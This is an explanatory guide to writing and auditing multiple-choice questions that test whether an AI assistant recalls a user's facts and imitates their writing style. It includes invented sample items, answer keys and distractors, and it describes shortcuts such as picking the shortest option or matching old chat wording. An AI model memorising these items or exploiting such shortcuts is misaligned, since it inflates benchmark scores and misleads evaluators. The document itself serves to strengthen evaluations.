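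The changes in style are much larger. C begins with a formal greeting, turns "you can" into "It is recommended that you" and has no catchphrase or emoji. It therefore differs from the key in formality, directness, emoji use and arguably humour. The contrast is hard to miss, but because these traits change together, a model's choice of C doesn't show which of them it missed.

C is also 30% longer than the key, at 48 words to 37. Some of this difference is a fair contrast, since Ruiqing writes concisely. But a model may choose a longer answer for reasons unrelated to her, and Hu and colleagues give no rule for the length of F1. A question writer can keep the lengths similar by changing features that take up little space, such as greetings, contractions and emoji.

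### Step 5: Write F2 by changing only the fact

F2 keeps the person's style but states something false. In option D, Ruiqing uses her catchphrase and an emoji but claims to have included three levels from the beginning. Hu and colleagues consider F2 the critical distractor.

They falsify facts in five ways, and the history of the alarm format can illustrate all of them. Besides the two levels, the chat shows that Ruiqing defined the format and finished it on 8 September, and that Xuexin needed it to design the notification templates. The false replies below are invented, but the last repeats a claim from the published question.

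| Method | True | False reply |
|---|---|---|
| Half-true detail: real names or dates with a made-up conclusion | Ruiqing emailed Xuexin the format on 8 September, with "info" still a possibility | "In the version I emailed you on the 8th, we dropped 'info' for good." |
| Wrong person: one person's work credited to another | Ruiqing defined the levels | "Mingzhi defined the levels, so check with him." |
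| Reversed time state: for instance, finished work described as unfinished | The format is finished | "Still working on the format. I'll send you the levels when it's done." |
| Inverted cause: cause and effect swapped | The templates depend on the format | "I based the levels on your templates, so change those first." |
| Altered quantity: a number or degree changed | There are two levels | "There are three levels: warning, critical and info." |

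The half-true detail is perhaps the hardest of the five to catch, because a model that checks the names and dates will find them correct. In another EverMemBench question, one wrong option gives the real name of a team's emergency plan but describes steps the team never agreed on. If a memory system finds the message that names the plan but misses the one that defines it, the model has no evidence against those steps.

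An earlier test took a more grammatical approach. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, made false versions of sentences from Wikipedia, news articles and expert answers. They also used five types of error, but defined most of them by the part of the sentence that changes. In one example, a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985 after finishing his term in another post. The false versions are:

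- *entity*: he became something else, namely the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands;
- *predicate*: he declined the position of Chief Justice;
- *circumstance*: it happened in 1987;
- *coreference*: "he" becomes "she";
- *link*: he became Chief Justice before finishing his term.

The two lists overlap. For example, crediting the wrong person is an entity error, and inverting a cause is a link error. A half-true detail has no single counterpart, since the false part could be anywhere in the sentence. Link errors made up only 2 to 4% of the errors in the finished tests, because fewer sentences can be changed this way. An author who wants to invert a cause will have to look for a suitable fact in step 1.

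Muhlgay and colleagues required each altered sentence to be false, grammatical, self-consistent and only a small edit away from the true one. If the true sentence says a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2017, and the false version moves the divorce to 2009, anyone can reject it without knowing the couple. To keep the edits small, they had the language model list its planned changes before writing each false sentence, which is a good habit for human authors too. When they checked samples by hand, about 98% of the sentences were false, but only 84 to 87% were self-consistent.

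Each additional error raises the risk of contradictions. *CECOR* (2026) presents a way to generate false claims for research on correcting factual errors, and it changes one step of a claim at a time to avoid them. Even a single false fact may require several changes of wording. For example, once the alarm format has three full levels, Ruiqing can no longer call "info" a reserved item, so F2 must drop or replace that statement.

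#### Plausible errors

The false fact must also be *professionally plausible*, which Hu and colleagues explain as describing an alternative decision that would have been reasonable. A model could use general knowledge alone to reject an alarm format with 60 levels, but not one with three levels.

A question writer can find plausible values for the wrong options by borrowing true ones. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) describes multiple-choice questions whose wrong options are architects or years taken from other entries in the same dataset. For a question about a chat history, the writer could check how many levels other parts of the project use.

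The false fact should ideally be no more plausible than the true one. "Info", "warning" and "critical" are a familiar set, so a model that hadn't seen the chat might well choose the replies with three levels. Some of its F2 answers would then come from a reasonable guess about software and have little to do with Ruiqing's voice.

#### The longer F2

Hu and colleagues also make F2 longer than the key by 10 to 20%. They reason that language models tend to prefer more detailed options, so the extra length makes F2 more tempting. For the 37-word alarm key, F2 should have 41 to 44 words.

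There is good evidence that lengthening a wrong option can lower a model's accuracy. *Stress Testing Generalization* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened one wrong option in standard exam questions without adding anything that helped to answer them. In a question about the capital of France, for example, "Berlin" gained a clause about its culture and landmarks. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in many subjects, the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B fell from 60% to 36%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 85% to 83%.

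Newer models also show length bias. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested models on matching photographs to descriptions. It compared questions with four short options to questions where the three wrong options were about twice as long as the right one.

| Descriptions without the name of the species or breed | All four options short | Only the right option short |
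|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, birds | 62.8% | 45.2% |
| o4-mini, birds | 66.0% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, birds | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o, dogs | 75.6% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini, dogs | 73.6% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, dogs | 69.2% | 57.5% |

Long wrong options lowered every score except Claude's on birds. But doubling the length is a much larger change than adding 10 to 20%, so these results support Hu and colleagues' reason for their rule but don't show that the rule makes much difference or that it does no harm.

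False replies can also turn out longer by accident, so an author who wants replies of equal length has to measure them. In RM-Bench, the test of reward models, the detailed wrong answers to chat prompts averaged 406 tokens and the right ones 351, although Liu and colleagues' method didn't call for longer wrong answers.

### Step 6: Write FF from F2

To write FF, the question writer takes F2's sentences and replaces only the expressions that carry the style. Hu and colleagues do this so that FF won't be so weak that a model can dismiss it at once. The new style should match F1's to keep the options balanced. FF will then usually be about as long as F2, and therefore longer than the key.

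The published question doesn't quite follow this recipe. The rule calls for option A to be F2 with a new style, but it reads like F1 with a new fact. A begins with the same words as C, then gives three levels where C gives two, and nothing in A's printed text corresponds to D's claim about extensibility. The four options are still balanced, so this does no harm here. An author can write FF from either F1 or F2, and should then compare it with both.

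### The missing-key rule

The question itself can undo this work by revealing the answer. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues use the *missing-key rule*, under which the question should describe a situation and leave out the evidence found in the chat history. They compare the question to a lock and the evidence to the key that opens it, so "key" here does not mean the correct option.

The alarm question gives Ruiqing's name and job, mentions that Xuexin has asked about the design of the alarm levels, and requests a draft. In the chat, Xuexin asked about adding an "info" level. If the question had included that detail, a model could have inferred that "info" wasn't one of the levels yet and ruled out options A and D without any memory of the chat.

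The author also has to keep the style out of the question. A request for "my usual relaxed reply" would reveal it, and so would a request written in Ruiqing's own style, since the model could pick the options that resemble the request. Although the published request is supposed to come from Ruiqing, it ends with a neutral "Please help me draft a reply" and contains no emoji or catchphrase. She wouldn't write that way, but the neutral wording suits the test.

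In some other questions, about applying the team's rules and decisions, Hu and colleagues replace technical terms with descriptions of what a thing does, so that a memory system can't find the evidence just by matching words. The alarm question keeps its technical terms, which probably makes the relevant messages easier to find. That seems right for a style question, because if most systems failed to find the fact, they would have to guess between two and three levels, and their answers would be harder to interpret.

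### A new question from scratch

The following invented question is set in a theatre. The person writes formally and most of her colleagues don't, which is the reverse of the alarm question.

*The fact.* On Monday, Marta Okafor wrote in the theatre's group chat that the new drapes had arrived and that the tailor would hem them on Tuesday. On Wednesday she wrote that the tailor had postponed her visit to Friday. There are no later messages about it.

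In about 200 messages, Marta's style is to greet people by name and write full sentences, without contractions or emoji. Most of her colleagues write as they talk. Everyone at the theatre is friendly, so the options don't vary in warmth.

*The question.* "On Thursday, Ben asks Marta about the new drapes. Which reply should the assistant draft for her?"

| Option | Reply |
|---|---|
| Key | "Good morning, Ben. The new drapes have arrived, but the tailor has not hemmed them yet. She is coming on Friday, so please leave them in their boxes." |
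| F1 | "Hiya Ben! So the new drapes are here but the tailor hasn't hemmed them yet. She's coming Friday, so just leave them in their boxes for now, yeah?" |
| F2 | "Good morning, Ben. The new drapes have arrived, and the tailor has already hemmed them. She came on Tuesday, so you may hang them whenever you are ready." |
| FF | "Hiya Ben! So the new drapes are here and the tailor's already hemmed them. She came Tuesday, so you can just hang them up whenever you're ready, yeah?" |

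Any two options differ in fact, in style or in both:

| Pair | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Key and F1 | "Good morning" becomes "Hiya", contractions appear, and the reply ends in "yeah?" | The tailor is coming on Friday, and the drapes stay in their boxes |
| F2 and FF | "Good morning" becomes "Hiya", contractions appear, and the reply ends in "yeah?" | The tailor came on Tuesday, and Ben can hang the drapes |
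| Key and F2 | A visit planned for Friday becomes one that happened on Tuesday, and the advice to Ben changes with it | Marta's greeting and full sentences |
| F1 and FF | A visit planned for Friday becomes one that happened on Tuesday, and the advice to Ben changes with it | The chatty style |
| Key and FF | Both fact and style | Only the subject |
| F1 and F2 | Both fact and style | Only the subject |

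The false fact is a reversed time state because it turns a planned visit into a completed one. It is plausible because Tuesday was the plan until Wednesday. A memory system that finds Monday's message but misses Wednesday's will lead the model towards F2 or FF, which is a realistic error for an assistant.

The question is in the third person so that it doesn't contain a sample of Marta's writing. It also doesn't mention the tailor, because if Ben asked when the tailor was coming, a model could infer that the tailor hadn't come yet.

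All four replies have 28 words. To apply Hu and colleagues' length rule, the author would lengthen F2 to 31 to 33 words, for instance by changing "on Tuesday" to "on Tuesday afternoon, as planned", and make the same change in FF.

A model that writes formally on everyone's behalf would choose the right style in Marta's question without knowing anything about her, but it would get the style wrong in the alarm question, where the right reply is casual. A test therefore needs roughly equal numbers of people who write formally and people who write casually, so that a model can't do well by favouring one style.

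## Checking the questions for shortcuts

Even four carefully balanced options can leave a *shortcut*, a way to find the correct answer without using the ability that the question tests. Options can also draw a model to a wrong answer for a reason unrelated to memory or style. Hu and colleagues put every candidate question through three filters, then gave the finished test to a model that had seen none of the chats.

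### The blind test

The first filter looks for questions that a model can answer without the chat history. Four models from different companies (Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B) see only the question and its options. Each gives an answer, its confidence and its reasoning. The results fall into four classes.

| Class | What the four models do | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A: serious leakage | Most pick the key with high confidence | Reject |
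| B: random guessing | Their answers scatter, with low confidence | Keep |
| C: strong distractors | Most pick a wrong option | Keep and mark as high quality |
| D: premium difficulty | One or two pick the key after sophisticated reasoning | Keep |

This filter can reject a good question by bad luck, but it seldom will. A majority of four models means at least three. If all four guessed at random, three or more would hit the key on about 5% of questions, and the requirement of high confidence spares most of those. Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026), in *RECON*, a test of memory over long documents, used a stricter rule and dropped a question if two of three models answered it without the document. Random guessing among four options would trigger that rule 16% of the time. (RECON mixes several question formats, so its own rate of bad luck is different. The rule removed 190 of its 1,604 questions.)

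Class D is harder to justify. Models in the blind test don't have access to the facts, so one that reasons its way to the key has probably found a clue in the question or the options, though it may have been lucky. This differs from a general knowledge exam, where a question that only the best students can solve is simply hard. An author should read the model's explanation and fix any clue it reveals.

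Clues that only the strongest models notice are a serious problem. Ovcharov (2026) found this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, saw only the options, in eight random orders, and picked the correct answer 38% of the time. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku got right in at least five of the eight orders, which left 8,128. Haiku scored 20% on those, below chance, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 52%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49%. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different vendors, as Hu and colleagues did.

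The correct answers in EverMemBench should also be harder to pick out blind than those in a law exam. A model that knows Ukrainian law can recognise a true legal statement without seeing the question, but it has no prior knowledge of how many alarm levels Ruiqing defined at a fictional company. Models can still judge which answer is more plausible, and newer models may do this better than the four used in the filter, so anyone testing a newer model should repeat the blind test with it.

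### Evidence grounding and the human audit

The second filter checks that exactly one part of the chat history supports the key. Hu and colleagues split each project's chats into segments that follow the subtasks in the project plan. In the *sufficiency* test, a model gets the question, the options and the segment that contains the evidence, and has to pick the key and cite the messages that support it. If it picks another option or answers "cannot determine", the question is dropped.

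The *uniqueness* test repeats this with each of the other segments. The model first has to choose one of the four options, and a wrong choice clears the segment. After a right choice, the model tries again with "cannot determine" added as an option. If it still picks the key, human reviewers decide whether the segment gives the answer. The second round is necessary because lucky guesses are common. A project has about 420 subtasks, so if there is one segment for each, a model that guessed would pick the key in about 105 of them.

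These checks make sense for the fact in a style question. Ruiqing's message of 9 September states the two alarm levels, and the question would be flawed if a later message contradicted it. The checks make much less sense for style. Hu and colleagues write that personal traits leave "no discrete evidence spans", yet the sufficiency test requires such a span, and they describe no exception for profile questions.

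A style question can still pass the filter if its segment contains a message that shows the person's style, as Ruiqing's does, but a model can then answer by imitating that one message. If a trait only becomes visible over months, a model with a single segment can't tell the key from F1, and the question will often fail. The filter therefore tends to keep the style questions that need the least user modelling.

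An author can avoid this by testing the two halves of the question separately:

- For the fact, show a model the evidence segment and offer only the key and F2.
- For the style, show it about 20 of the person's messages on other subjects and offer only the key and F1.

The style half of a question should work with several different samples of the user's messages, because a lasting trait appears in most of them. If it works with only one sample, that is a bad sign. As a control, the question writer can swap in messages from a colleague with the opposite style. The model should then switch to F1. If it still picks the key, it is using something other than the messages.

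The third filter is a human audit. Reviewers start with the questions that raised warnings and spot-check the others. They judge whether a person would naturally ask the question, whether the key is unambiguous and follows from the evidence, whether the wrong options are deceptive enough, and whether the evidence supports the whole chain of reasoning. A question that fails any of these criteria is revised and retested, or discarded. Style questions most need a human reader to judge whether the key sounds like the person and F1 doesn't, but none of the four criteria directly covers this.

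### A score below chance

As a final check, Hu and colleagues gave the finished questions to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, in the zero-context condition. The table shows the results for the multiple-choice questions, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Questions | Number | Right answers | Expected from guessing | Distance from chance, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
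| Style | 176 | 31 (17.6%) | 44 | −2.3 |
| Skill | 169 | 44 (26.0%) | 42 | +0.3 |
| Role | 196 | 52 (26.5%) | 49 | +0.5 |
| Applying rules and decisions | 1,097 | 111 (10.1%) | 274 | −11.4 |

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a guesser's score and the average for guessing. For 176 questions with four options, it is √(176 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 5.7 questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored 13 questions below the guessing average on style, which is 2.3 standard errors. A guesser would score that low only once or twice in a hundred tries. The skill and role scores are what a guesser would get.

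Hu and colleagues take these results to confirm that the questions require memory. The results do show that this model couldn't find the keys without the chats. But it scored below chance, so something led it away from the keys, and there are two likely explanations.

The first is that the model tends to pick the distractors. A false fact may be more plausible than the true one, or a false reply may be more detailed. In style questions, a model without information about the person may also tend to choose a neutral, polite draft. If the key is casual and full of emoji, this tendency leads it to pick F1 or FF.

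The second is that the blind test removed the questions that models guess correctly. Suppose that on 36 of 100 candidate questions, all models pick the same option for some reason unrelated to the truth, and that this option happens to be the key on nine of them. On the other 64, the models guess at random and get 16 right, so they start with 25 right answers out of 100, which is chance. The blind test then removes the nine questions where the popular option was the key, leaving 16 right answers out of 91. That is 17.6%, the same as the score on style, even though the distractors were on average no more attractive than the keys.

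Ovcharov's exam shows that the second effect is real, since Haiku scored below chance on the questions it had filtered. But the effect on other models was small. Of the first 12 that Ovcharov tested, none scored more than 1.4 percentage points below what its preference for certain answer positions would earn. By contrast, GPT-4.1-mini scored 7.4 points below chance on EverMemBench, although it also wasn't one of the four models in that benchmark's blind test. The comparison is loose because Ovcharov's exam still contained clues that could have raised scores.

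The skill and role questions went through the same blind test and follow the same length rule as the style questions, but GPT-4.1-mini didn't score below chance on them. This suggests that something in the style options caused the low score on those questions. My best guess is that the model tends to pick neutral drafts.

The two explanations predict different wrong answers. If neutral drafts attract the model, it should pick F1 and FF more often than F2. If length does, it should pick F2 and FF. An author who kept the rejected questions can also run the zero-context check on all the candidates. If the score is already below chance there, the filter can't be the cause.

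A score below chance matters less for cheating than one above it. If a model scores 17% on four-option items without seeing the question, a test-taker who avoids the model's pick and guesses among the other three options gets only 28%. Ovcharov calls such a set "as exploitable" as one on which the model scores 39%, because a test-taker could do the opposite of what the model does, but this is too strong. Scores below chance are a greater problem for interpreting results. If a model scores 18% on style with no history and 25% with a memory system, the memory has probably helped, although 25% looks like guessing. Each model's score with memory should therefore appear next to its own zero-context score.

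### Longer false answers

Because F2 must be 10 to 20% longer than the key and FF is modelled on F2, the false pair is usually the longer pair. A test-taker who notices this can discard the two longest options and guess between the key and F1, which gives a 50% chance of being right without any knowledge of the chats. Picking the shortest option should work about as well. It fails only when F1 or FF is shorter than the key, and for a concise writer such as Ruiqing, F1 will usually be longer.

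Length also makes wrong answers harder to interpret. A model that has learned Ruiqing's style but none of the facts should pick F2 half the time. If it has also learned that the shorter option is usually right, it will pick the key every time and appear to have learned the facts. If it is instead biased toward longer options, it will pick F2 every time, and its errors will appear to come from relying on style.

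Hu and colleagues use an automated auditor to check whether unequal lengths reveal the answer in their questions about applying rules and decisions, but they describe no such check for profile questions. GPT-4.1-mini's low zero-context score doesn't rule out this shortcut, because nobody had told the model about the length rule or trained it on similar questions.

#### Do models favour longer options?

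Many models favor longer answer options, but how strongly depends on the model and on how much other information it has to choose by. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened the right option on MMLU, accuracy rose from 60% to 89% for the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 85% to 90% for GPT-4o. They also lengthened wrong options. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by one percentage point when the longer version had fewer than 10 tokens, and by five points when it had 10 to 20.

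Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that the length of the options affects answers more when the evidence is weak. Long wrong options lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 6 points, instead of 18, when the descriptions of birds included the species name. Blurring the photographs strengthened the bias. If the same holds for chats, a memory system that retrieves little useful evidence will produce more F2 answers partly because F2 is longer, and these answers will look like a preference for persona over truth.

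The two studies had different results when all the wrong options were long. Zhao and colleagues found that text models chose the right option more often, perhaps because it stood out, while in the other study most of the models given photographs chose it less often. Neither study tested the arrangement in the matrix, where two options are slightly longer than the other two, so we don't know how large the effect is in EverMemBench or whether it always favours F2.

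#### What educators advise

Educators treat unequal option lengths as a flaw. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) applied a rubric of 19 rules for writing multiple-choice questions to 12 AI benchmarks. Educators have used the rubric for about two decades and consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more rules. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, BenchMarker flagged differences in option length in 52% of questions. In a revised version, this fell to 43%, but mismatched grammar between questions and options rose from 68% to 79%. Anyone who evens out option lengths should therefore rerun the other checks.

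If long options attract models, a model that picks the shorter key has passed a harder test, and its score means more. This is a reason to use Hu and colleagues' rule in a test that reports only accuracy, as long as nobody trains a model to exploit the rule, but not in a matrix, whose purpose is to show why a model went wrong.

#### Varying the longer pair

An author can fix this by varying which pair is longer, for example by dividing the questions into four equal groups and lengthening a different pair in each.

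| Longer pair | Guessing between the two shorter options | Guessing between the two longer options |
|---|---|---|
| False: F2 and FF | 50% | 0% |
| True: key and F1 | 0% | 50% |
| In-style: key and F2 | 0% | 50% |
| Off-style: F1 and FF | 50% | 0% |
| **Average** | **25%** | **25%** |

Length then gives no advantage overall. The padding must be harmless, which is harder for the true pair because any added detail must also be true. If the person is notably terse, the author should not use verbosity to distinguish the styles, since a longer correct answer might no longer sound like them.

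A report should also give results separately for questions where the false pair is longer and questions where the true pair is longer. Suppose a model picks F2 on 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. Length then explains much of why the model picks F2, but the average of 20% would not show this.

Small groups make such comparisons imprecise. With 176 style questions, each group would have 44, and a 20% share of F2 answers would have a standard error of 6 points. Writing each question in two versions, one with a longer false pair and one with a longer true pair, would be better because differences in difficulty between questions would cancel out. Atabuzzaman and colleagues similarly used four versions of each question: all options long, all short, only the right one short, and only the right one long.

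If a test already exists, its author can at least group the questions by the ratio of F2's length to the key's and report the results for each group.

### Keys that copy the chat

A model can also answer a style question by finding an old message and picking the option that resembles it. In the alarm question, the assistant has to draft a reply that Ruiqing has already written, and the correct option follows her message almost line by line.

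| Part | Ruiqing's message of 9 September | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Good question!" | "Good question!" |
| Levels | "only includes 'warning' and 'critical' for now" | "currently only has 'warning' and 'critical'" |
| Third level | "I will note and reserve the possibility of 'info'" | "I'll add 'info' as a reserved item" |
| Advice | "proceed with these two levels for now" | "develop with the existing two" |
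| Fallback | "just add a default logic" | "add a default case as a fallback" |
| Ending | Wink | Wink |

F1 has the same facts as the key but lacks its opening and wink, and F2 has the same opening but different facts. A program that picked the option closest to Ruiqing's message would choose the key without using any information about how she usually writes. The sufficiency test may encourage such keys, because a key that repeats a message is easy to support from one segment.

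The shortcut helps only if a model sees the original wording, as a full-context model does. The memory systems that Hu and colleagues tested all chose F1 on this question, perhaps because they had stored the facts but not the wording. Comparing full-context models with memory systems may therefore partly measure which of them could copy the original wording.

A test's author can measure how often shared wording gives away the key by running a program that picks the option sharing the most words with any single message in the chats. If the program scored well above 25% on style questions, the author would need to rewrite the keys. Ovcharov used a similar baseline to check whether the exam's keys were quotations, searching 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option. In 19.6% of questions, the search found exactly one of the four options, and that option was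 the key 65% of the time. The search therefore identified the key in only 13% of all questions, so quotation couldn't explain how models recognised the keys.

One solution is to paraphrase. The key keeps the facts and the traits but expresses both in new ways:

> "Just 'warning' and 'critical' so far! 'Info' is reserved but hasn't been used yet. I'd build for those two and add a default for anything else."

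This is still casual, direct and funny, but it drops the catchphrase and the wink. The other three options need to be paraphrased too, or the key will be the only one that doesn't resemble the chat. If a model tested on both versions chooses the key over F1 far less often after the paraphrase, it was probably matching text.

A stronger solution is to ask for a reply on a new topic. Suppose Mingzhi asks Ruiqing how many colours the alarm list on the dashboard will need. She never answered that question in the chat, but her design implies the answer:

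> "Two! One for 'warning', one for 'critical'. Keep a spare pot of paint for 'info' 😂"

The number in F2 would be three. The model now has to get the fact from one message and the style from others, which is closer to what a real assistant does. The drawback is that the model must also infer that two levels need two colours. To check that this inference isn't what makes models fail, the author can supply the original message and see whether they still pick F2.

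### Answering from the options alone

The zero-context check keeps the question. Removing the question too helps to locate a leak. If a model does well with the question and options but only at chance with the options alone, the question is helping to reveal the answer. If it does well with the options alone, the options themselves reveal the answer.

In other tests, models often score well without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 56% on ARC, a test of school science. For a question about a device that demonstrates a heat-producing reaction, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a car engine because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model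 no longer chose the correct answer.

Often, though, the models inferred the missing question and answered it. When they got an ARC question right, their reconstructed question matched the real one 83% of the time. BenchMarker treats this as mostly harmless, because the model still needs the relevant knowledge. It counts a shortcut only when the model picks the correct answer but reconstructs the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this rule reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%.

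That allowance shouldn't apply to a fact-versus-style matrix. Anyone can tell from the four alarm replies that the question was about alarm levels, but that doesn't reveal how many levels there are or how Ruiqing writes. A model that picks the correct reply must have used some other clue.

A model that is only prompted may also miss clues that a trained model would find. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that learned to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 83% on a newer version of TruthfulQA with two options per question, where guessing gets 50%. An author could train a similar model on most of EverMemBench's 541 profile questions and test it on the rest. If the length rule has left a usable pattern, this model should find it.

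Strategies that need no model, such as always picking the longest, shortest or first option, are worth trying before any of this. None of them scored above 30% on the Ukrainian exam, but always picking the shortest option should score far higher in a matrix that follows the length rule.

The order of the options needs checking too, since models favour certain positions. With the question hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45% of the time and the first only 8%. Its accuracy was 12% when the correct answer came first and 65% when it came last. Ovcharov separated this position preference from real clues by placing the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, an average of 25%, however strongly it prefers one position. Sonnet's added up to 143%, an average of 36%, so it was also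 using something in their content.

For a matrix, four rotations of the options put the key and each distractor in every position once. This keeps a model's bias toward one position from inflating its count of F1 or F2 answers. Rotation doesn't remove a clue in an option's text, because the text moves with the option.

### Human solvers

People who try to answer the questions will notice problems that reviewers miss, because a reviewer who knows the answer key can easily find reasons for it. Moharir and colleagues had three students answer each of 200 RECON questions without seeing the key or each other's answers. The students read a packet of relevant evidence, about four entries per question, instead of whole case files of up to 100,000 tokens. The majority agreed with the key on 173 questions. The researchers examined the other 27 and found no wrong keys, though at least two students had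 flagged eight of the 200 questions as ambiguous.

For a style question, the packet should contain the message that states the fact and a few dozen of the person's messages on other subjects. A second group should see only the question and options, to measure how well people can guess without the packet. If readers with the packet pick F2, the false fact may have some support in the chat. If they split between the key and F1, the contrast in style is too weak or the key is a poor imitation. In that case, a model that picks F1 has done no worse than a careful human.

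## Scoring which kind of wrong answer a model picks

Once the questions have passed these checks, the obvious score is accuracy, the share of questions on which a system picks the key. But accuracy treats F1, F2 and FF as the same mistake, which wastes the effort of writing three different distractors. Suppose two invented systems each answer 100 questions:

| System | Key | F1 (true, off-style) | F2 (false, in-style) | FF (false, off-style) |
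|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 52 | 7 | 13 |
| B | 28 | 7 | 52 | 13 |

Models A and B both have an accuracy of 28%, but A usually picks a true reply in the wrong voice, while B usually picks a made-up fact in the right voice. Someone who saw only the accuracy might conclude that both were guessing.

### Fact score and style score

Let *c*, *f1*, *f2* and *ff* be the shares of questions on which a system picks the key, F1, F2 and FF. Two sums separate the abilities:

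- **fact score** = *c* + *f1*, the share of answers with the right fact;
- **style score** = *c* + *f2*, the share of answers with the right style.

Two of the four options have the right fact and two have the right style, so random guessing would average 50% on each score. Model A scores 80% on fact and 35% on style, while model B scores 35% on fact and 80% on style.

If A and B each drafted 100 replies for Dana and made mistakes at the same rates, A would give the right meeting day in 80, but 65 wouldn't sound like her. Dana would have to rewrite most of A's replies or send them with exclamation marks that might puzzle her colleagues. B would sound like her in 80 replies but give the wrong day in 65, and 52 of its replies would both sound like her and give the wrong day.

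The two scores also separate a model that can recognize only the right facts from one that can recognize only the right style, although both have an accuracy of 50%.

| The model knows | Key | F1 | F2 | FF | Fact score | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and style | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Facts only | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Style only | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
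| Neither | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Most systems can identify the correct fact on some questions. If a system does so on a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, its fact score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* is twice the fact score minus one. By this formula, A could identify the correct fact on 60% of the questions. For style, the same formula gives −30%, which is impossible for a share. A does worse than guessing on style because something steers it away from the user's voice, perhaps a bias toward neutral, polite drafts.

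If a system judges fact and style independently, its accuracy is the fact score times the style score. For A, that is 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28. A's builders would gain more from improving style than fact recall, because perfect recall would raise accuracy only to 35%, while a style score of 80% would raise it to 64%. B's builders would gain more from improving fact recall.

A model can spread its errors evenly over the three distractors without guessing at random. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning with proverbs, the small model Gemma 3 270M spread its errors evenly over the types of distractor, yet it picked option D 89.6% of the time. It was choosing by position, which was unrelated to the type of distractor. An even spread therefore shows only that the content of the options didn't affect the model's choices.

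Ordinary benchmarks also lose information by ignoring which wrong answer a model favours. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analysed 189 language models' answers to 31,554 multiple-choice questions. They found that including this detail adds 101% to the average question's Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the answers determine a model's ability. That is about equivalent to doubling the number of questions.

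Accuracy is still good enough to rank models on a single general ability. When Fei and colleagues estimated ability from correctness alone, the ranking correlated at 0.979 with the ranking from all the information. Using only the identity of the wrong answers gave 0.943. But A and B each lack a different one of two abilities, which a ranking on one scale can't show.

### The persona-over-fact share

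The **persona-over-fact share** is *f2* / (*f1* + *f2*). Among answers that are wrong in exactly one respect, it is the proportion that match the style but get the fact wrong. It is 7/59, or 12%, for A and 52/59, or 88%, for B. Guessing gives 50%.

The score's name suggests a preference, but a model that doesn't know the facts can get the same number. B might have scored 88% because its memory system never found the relevant messages.

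The share also doesn't measure how often a system goes wrong. A system that picks the key 95 times, F2 four times and FF once has a share of 100% based on only four mistakes. Reports should therefore always give the four counts next to the share.

### A simple choice model

The scores don't explain how a system weighs fact against style within one question. A simple model of choice does this by giving each option a weight. Let *fact* be 1 for a true option and 0 for a false one, and let *style* be 1 for an in-style option and 0 for an off-style one. The probability of picking an option is then proportional to

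exp(*bf* × *fact* + *bs* × *style*).

Here *bf* measures how strongly truth attracts the system and *bs* how strongly the person's style does. The key has weight exp(*bf* + *bs*), F1 has exp(*bf*), F2 has exp(*bs*) and FF has 1. The key and F2 differ only in fact, so dividing their shares leaves exp(*bf*). The key and F1 differ only in style, so dividing theirs leaves exp(*bs*). Taking logarithms gives

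*bf* = ln(*c*/*f2*) and *bs* = ln(*c*/*f1*).

For A, *bf* = ln(28/7) = 1.39 and *bs* = ln(28/52) = −0.62. A is therefore four times as likely to pick a true option as a false one in the same style, and about half as likely to pick an in-style option as an off-style one with the same fact. For B, *bf* = −0.62 and *bs* = 1.39.

If the model is right, the persona-over-fact share is also how often the system would pick F2 if F1 were the only alternative. For B, that should be 88% of the time. An author can test this prediction by offering B just those two options.

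The other pairs of options should also give the same two numbers, since F1 and FF differ only in fact, and F2 and FF only in style. For A, ln(52/13) is again 1.39 because the example was built to fit, but real systems may not fit. Suppose a system finds the person's original message on 40 of 100 questions, copies both fact and style from it, and guesses on the other 60. It picks the key 55 times and each distractor 15 times. Comparing the key with F2 gives *bf* = 1.30, but comparing F1 with FF gives zero. Under the model, fact and style are separate judgements, but this system either copies both from one message or guesses. Its accuracy of 55% is also higher than the product of its two scores, 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%.

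Mixing easy and hard questions can have the same effect. If a system does well on both fact and style for talkative employees and badly on both for quiet ones, the two judgements will look linked in the pooled results, even if they are independent for each employee.

Zero counts are another problem, because a system that never picks F2 gets an infinite *bf*. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts, but with few errors the result depends heavily on the added 0.5.

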